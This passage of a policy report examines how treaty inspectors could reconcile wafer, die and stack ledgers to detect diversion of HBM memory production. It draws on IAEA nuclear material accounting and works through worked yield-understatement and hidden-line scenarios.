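A state could declare every finished stack truthfully and still prepare to make many more by storing core dies, just as it could store wafers. If it stored 2 million good dies a month for a year, then at a stack yield of 80 percent it could later assemble enough 12-high stacks for 200,000 accelerators. The count would not include these dies until the state assembled them into stacks.

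The count also can't reveal lines that the state hasn't declared. If those lines send their stacks to an undeclared packaging plant, the receipts at declared plants will still balance.

A count of finished stacks also doesn't show how much capacity is idle, and so how fast output could grow. The number of test machines gives a rough idea, since each can test only a limited number of stacks a day, but a government leaving the treaty could shorten or skip the test.

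## Reconciling wafers, dies and stacks across plants

A maker that reports truthfully at one stage can still cheat at another. An inspector who counts only the wafers leaving a fab can't tell how many stacks they became, and one who counts only finished stacks can't tell how many dies the maker held back. But every die in a stack came from a wafer and passed through every plant in between, so an inspector with counts from several plants can check whether they agree.

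### A ledger for each plant

Suppose each plant keeps a monthly ledger for every kind of item it handles:

**opening stock + receipts = shipments + scrap + closing stock + unexplained remainder**

Receipts include items that the plant makes itself, and shipments include items that go on to the next stage in the same building. Stock includes unfinished work, so a wafer that enters the fab in January stays in the fab's stock until it leaves months later. This means nobody has to match January's wafers with July's stacks.

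The table shows one month of the earlier example, in which a state turns 100,000 wafers of core dies into 12-high stacks. The stocks and the 2,000 scrapped wafers are invented, and the stack figures are rounded.

| Entry | Wafers at the fab | Core dies | Stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 | 10,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Receipts | 102,000 started | 50,000,000, on 100,000 wafers | 3,333,333 assembled |
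| Shipments | 100,000 to the stacking plant | 40,000,000 into stacks | 2,666,666 to customers |
| Scrap | 2,000 | 10,000,000 | 666,667 |
| Closing stock | 400,000 | 10,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Remainder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit changes from wafers to dies and then from dies to stacks. Both conversions are exact, at 500 dies to a wafer and 12 core dies to a stack. Only the amount of scrap depends on yield. An inspector who could count all the scrap could therefore calculate the yield instead of assuming it.

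Each shipment should also appear as a receipt in another plant's ledger. If a Korean fab reports sending 25,000 wafers to Indiana and the Indiana plant reports receiving 24,000, then 1,000 wafers, enough for about 26,700 stacks, are either in transit or missing. Both plants should record batch numbers so the inspector can see which wafers haven't arrived.

Base dies need a separate ledger, starting at the foundry or fab that makes them. Each stack needs one base die whatever its height, as 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* explains. So dividing the number of core dies used by the number of base dies used gives the average stack height, which is 12 in the example.

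Makers will soon change that height. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to begin volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). TrendForce expects 8-high HBM4 to overtake 12-high later that year (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). If the maker in the example switched to 8-high stacks, the same 40 million good core dies would need 5 million base dies instead of 3.33 million. An inspector who didn't know about the switch might suspect that the extra base dies were going to a secret line.

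### "Material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of ledger. The IAEA calls the remainder "material unaccounted for" (MUF), and its safeguards glossary gives the equation:

**MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE**

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the stock the operator physically finds at the end. The IAEA also compares what one site reports shipping with what the next reports receiving, and informs states of the results twice a year.

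At plants that handle whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a remainder of zero and investigates anything else. At plants that handle powders or liquids, it expects some remainder because no measurement is perfect. A 1 percent error on a tonne of plutonium is 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a nuclear explosive.

HBM is easier to account for in this respect. Wafers, dies and stacks are all separate items, so a treaty could require a remainder of zero at every stage.

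The comparison with nuclear material fails for scrap. A laboratory can measure the plutonium in scrap, but a failed HBM stack looks and weighs the same as a good one, and only a tester can tell them apart. The maker owns the tester and keeps the yield secret, and the yield rises from month to month. A maker can therefore hide good stacks by recording them as failures, and its ledger will still balance. The IAEA lists the nuclear equivalent, overstating discards, among its examples of concealment.

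Two more of those examples would work with memory. An operator can replace missing items with dummies, or borrow items from another site during an inspection. Inspectors could make borrowing harder by counting the stock at all of a company's plants on the same day and checking the serial numbers inside the stacks.

Under IAEA rules, full safeguards begin once nuclear material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Before that point, states with standard agreements must still report many imports and exports of uranium and thorium. Because the rule depends on the material's condition, it applies whatever the operator calls the building. An HBM annex could similarly start full accounting once, for example, a core die passes the wafer test, and require only reports of transfers before then.

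The schedule for closing plants' ledgers could follow the IAEA's approach, which bases timing on how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. By the same reasoning, inspectors should check finished stacks more often than half-processed wafers, which need months of further work.

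### A yield declared five points too low

In the example, the true stack yield is 80 percent. Suppose the maker declares 75 percent:

| Stacks in the month | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled | 3,333,333 | 3,333,333 |
| Failed | 666,667 | 833,333 |
| Passed | 2,666,666 | 2,500,000 |

About 167,000 good stacks a month go unrecorded, enough for about 21,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The wafer and core-die ledgers contain no false entries, so checking them does not reveal the unrecorded stacks.

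**Witnessing the destruction of scrap** is the most direct check. The maker claims 833,333 failed stacks but has only 666,667, so a fifth of its declared scrap doesn't exist. If the stacks were the size of SK hynix's HBM4, a month's declared scrap would fill only about 90 litres. Inspectors could estimate the number of stacks by weight and then watch them being destroyed.

The maker could fill the gap with dummy stacks built from failed core dies. It has 10 million of these dies a month, and 167,000 dummy stacks would use only 2 million. Inspectors could catch this by retesting some of the scrap before it is destroyed. A stack that genuinely failed probably has one or a few faults, while a dummy would have dead dies throughout. If a fifth of the scrap were dummies, a random sample of 14 stacks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

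**Sampled test records** are useful even if the maker has destroyed its scrap. If inspectors watched 1,000 randomly chosen tests, the yield they saw would normally be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true yield, close enough to tell 80 percent from 75. They should choose stacks from many base wafers, since faults often cluster. The operator might tighten the pass limits while inspectors watched, which would lower the measured yield. The IAEA handles a similar problem by having operators measure reference samples that it supplies, and an HBM inspectorate could keep stacks of known quality for the same purpose.

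Base-die purchases limit how the maker can cover up the false yield, though they don't reveal it directly, because the maker assembled as many stacks as it declared. The maker might avoid the scrap check by claiming that it assembled only 3.125 million stacks, of which 80 percent passed. But it would then have bought about 208,000 too many base dies and have to explain 2.5 million missing core dies. Dummies need base dies too, so the maker would have to buy extra ones or save those that had failed their own tests.

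Inspectors should count good base dies, because a wafer count can mislead. Hardwareluxx's *Samsung* cites an industry estimate that Samsung produces about 15,000 base wafers a month for HBM4. At SK hynix's stack size, those wafers would hold about 6.7 million base dies. Yet Samsung was reportedly using 75,000 core-die wafers a month for HBM4, which at 500 dies per wafer could fill at most 3.1 million 12-high stacks.

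A base-die yield of 47 percent would explain that gap. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 1c DRAM Expansion for HBM4 in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek* (2025), the yield in test production had passed 40 percent in April 2025, but it had probably improved by the following year. Samsung may also have been building up base dies for later stacks, or one of the wafer estimates may be wrong. An inspector could use a base-die ledger to find out which explanation is correct.

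**Customer receipts** expose the false yield only if the hidden stacks go to a declared packaging plant, which would then report receiving more stacks than the maker reported shipping. Sean reports a TrendForce forecast that Nvidia and Google together will account for about 73 percent of HBM demand in 2027, so checking the receipts of a few buyers would cover much of the market.

The company's accounts and staff could also reveal the hidden stacks. Sean reports an average price of $1.67 per gigabit for 2026, so the stacks would be worth about $80 million a month. If the company is listed, its auditors might ask why it was throwing away so much. Many engineers would know the true yield. Scher and Thiergart suggest whistleblower programmes and interviews as ways to test claims about chip production.

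### Samsung's HBM4 yield in 2026

Agreeing on a standard yield for each product would not spare inspectors this work, because yields can change faster than even the manufacturer expects. TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026), which relays a Korean newspaper, reports that Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from below 60 percent in February 2026 to 80 percent by August, a level the company had aimed to reach only at the end of the year.

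Suppose a treaty had fixed the assumed yield at 60 percent in February. In the example, inspectors would expect 2 million good stacks a month from 3.33 million attempts. By August the maker could produce 2.67 million, declare 2 million and hide the rest, enough for 83,000 accelerators a month. If the treaty had fixed the yield at 80 percent instead, an honest maker would have seemed to be hiding that many stacks in February.

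Even a recent yield figure goes out of date quickly. A rise of 20 points in six months averages 3.3 points a month, or 111,000 more good stacks each month than the month before. A maker in such a ramp could understate its yield by five points just by reporting the figure from six weeks earlier. Rounding matters too. Ten days after the first report, TrendForce described the same newspaper's figure as having "approached 80%". If that meant 78 percent rather than 80, the difference in the example would be about 67,000 good stacks a month, enough for 8,300 accelerators.

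It is also unclear whether the reported HBM4 yield covers stacking alone or the dies as well. Korean press reports credit the rise partly to Samsung's bonding process and partly to its 1c DRAM, whose yield had passed 80 percent early in the year. If the HBM4 figure covers stacking alone, a wafer of 500 dies produced about 20 stacks in February and 26.7 in August. If it covers both, the wafer produced 25 in February and 33.3 in August. At 75,000 wafers a month, August output could therefore be 2 million or 2.5 million stacks.

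Companies also use several tests for the same product. TweakTown's *Samsung's 1c DRAM yields leap* quotes an insider who said Samsung's 2025 yield goals for 1c DRAM were 60 percent in cold tests and 70 to 80 percent in hot tests. In July 2026 a Samsung executive told staff that the yield of HBM4E, the next version of HBM, had passed 70 percent in "reliability tests", according to Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026). Unless the annex named the test, a state could choose whichever figure suited it.

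None of these percentages comes from a Samsung announcement. The German investor article *Samsung Aktie Prognose* (2026) points out that Samsung publicly describes the yield only as stable. The annex should therefore record how many items entered each test, how many passed and the test conditions, and the inspectorate should calculate the yield.

### A check against world output

Inspectors could also compare the sum of all declarations with outside market estimates. In May 2025 TrendForce forecast that makers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. That is about 104 million stacks if each holds 36 gigabytes (288 gigabits), enough for 13 million accelerators with eight stacks each. If each stack holds 24 gigabytes, it is about 156 million stacks.

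Later estimates suggest a higher total. TrendForce expected Samsung to have 28 percent of the market in 2026, according to *Samsung Aktie Prognose*. KB Securities forecast 11.2 billion gigabits for Samsung, and dividing that by 28 percent gives a market total of 40 billion gigabits, or about 139 million stacks. The result is rough because it combines two firms' forecasts, and TrendForce's share may refer to revenue instead of gigabits.

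The capacity of the via lines gives an upper estimate of stack output. Sean reports TrendForce's starting points for 2027 as 180,000 wafers a month for Samsung and 200,000 for SK hynix. Adding the 100,000 expected from Micron by the end of 2026 brings the total to 480,000 a month, or 5.76 million a year. At the example's 26.7 stacks per wafer, that would yield about 154 million stacks a year. Actual output in 2026 was probably lower, because makers reached that capacity only gradually and didn't keep every line full.

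These figures for world output range from 104 million to 154 million stacks a year. The maker that understated its yield by five percentage points would hide 2 million stacks a year, less than 2 percent of even the lowest figure. Comparing declarations with world output could therefore reveal that a state had confused gigabits with gigabytes, but not that this maker had understated its yield.

Another rough check uses HBM's share of wafers and of bits. HBM's 22 percent of the three large makers' DRAM wafer starts will supply only 9 percent of their DRAM bits, according to the TrendForce estimates in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲*. From those shares, a wafer of other DRAM yields about 2.9 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM:

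**(0.22 ÷ 0.78) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 2.9**

TrendForce's November figure of 23 percent, reported in IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行*, gives a result of 3.0. Both results are close to Micron's trade ratio of three, so the estimates are fairly consistent. An inspectorate could calculate the same ratio for each state. A ratio of five would need explaining, but understating the stack yield by five points would only raise the ratio from 3.0 to 3.2, and ordinary differences between makers could have the same effect.

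Yields will probably keep changing in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60 percent, while its figures for Samsung's and SK hynix's via lines imply 42 percent more capacity by the end of that year. Micron's expansion may fill some of the gap, but TrendForce is probably also assuming better yields or busier lines. It expects HBM dies to get larger again, so inspectors would also have to update the number of dies per wafer.

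### Undeclared wafers on a declared stacking line

A state could also leave wafers out of the ledger. Suppose a fab starts 5,000 extra HBM wafers a month, records them as DDR5 and sends them to a declared stacking plant. Those wafers would yield about 133,000 stacks a month, enough for nearly 17,000 accelerators. The fab's total for all DRAM would still be correct, and its declared HBM shipments would match the stacking plant's declared receipts.

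The false entries are harder to maintain at the stacking plant. The extra wafers supply 2 million good core dies, which need about 167,000 base dies. The plant therefore receives 3.5 million base dies and runs 3.5 million final tests, but declares only 3.33 million assembled stacks. An inspector could find the 5 percent difference in the foundry's delivery records or the testers' logs. Unannounced checks of batch numbers might also reveal wafers that the fab never listed as HBM.

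If the treaty capped wafers instead of stacks, a state could declare all 2.8 million good stacks but claim that they came from 100,000 wafers. To make the figures fit, it would have to overstate its die yield as 84 percent, an improvement that would look normal during a ramp. But the plant would have 10.5 million failed dies, while the declared yield implied only 8 million. Witnessed scrapping would again expose the lie unless the state secretly disposed of the other 2.5 million.

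### Declared wafers on a hidden stacking line

Now suppose the fab declares all 100,000 HBM wafers but sends 5,000 of them to a secret stacking line. The declared plants again lose about 133,000 stacks a month. Customers receive everything the declared stacking plant actually ships, so their receipts match.

The fab has to account for the missing wafers. If it lists them as shipped to the declared plant, that plant receives 95,000 wafers against 100,000 on the fab's list. If it lists them as scrap or stock, inspectors can ask to see them. At 25 wafers to a box, the missing 5,000 would fill 200 boxes a month.

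When one company owns both plants, it can falsify the receipt as well. The stacking plant then claims that it received 100,000 wafers and got only 38 million good dies from them, a die yield of 76 percent. The company is again understating yield, but one stage earlier. The plant would have to show 12 million failed dies but would have only 9.5 million, so inspectors should witness the scrapping of core dies as well as of stacks.

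The table brings the three cases together.

| Diversion | Counts that still agree | Combination that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack yield understated | Wafers, core dies and base dies | Stacks assembled, compared with passes and witnessed, retested scrap |
| Undeclared wafers sent to a declared line | Total DRAM wafers at the fab; declared HBM shipments and receipts | Base-die deliveries and tester logs, compared with declared stacks assembled |
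| Declared wafers sent to a hidden line | The declared line's stack shipments and customers' receipts | Fab shipments, compared with receipts at the declared line; witnessed wafer and die scrap; physical counts of stock |

The hidden line also needs about 167,000 base dies a month. If a declared foundry supplies them, it will sell more base dies than the declared stacking plants receive. Comparing the two numbers would be a stronger check on SK hynix, which buys its HBM4 base dies from another company, than on Samsung or Micron.

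A state could also run the entire chain in secret, with undeclared wafers, its own base dies, and a hidden stacking line and packaging plant. No declared ledger would then contain a false entry. Baker explains that the IAEA relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites, and follows up by investigating the suspected sites. An HBM inspectorate would need similar tips and the right to visit undeclared sites.
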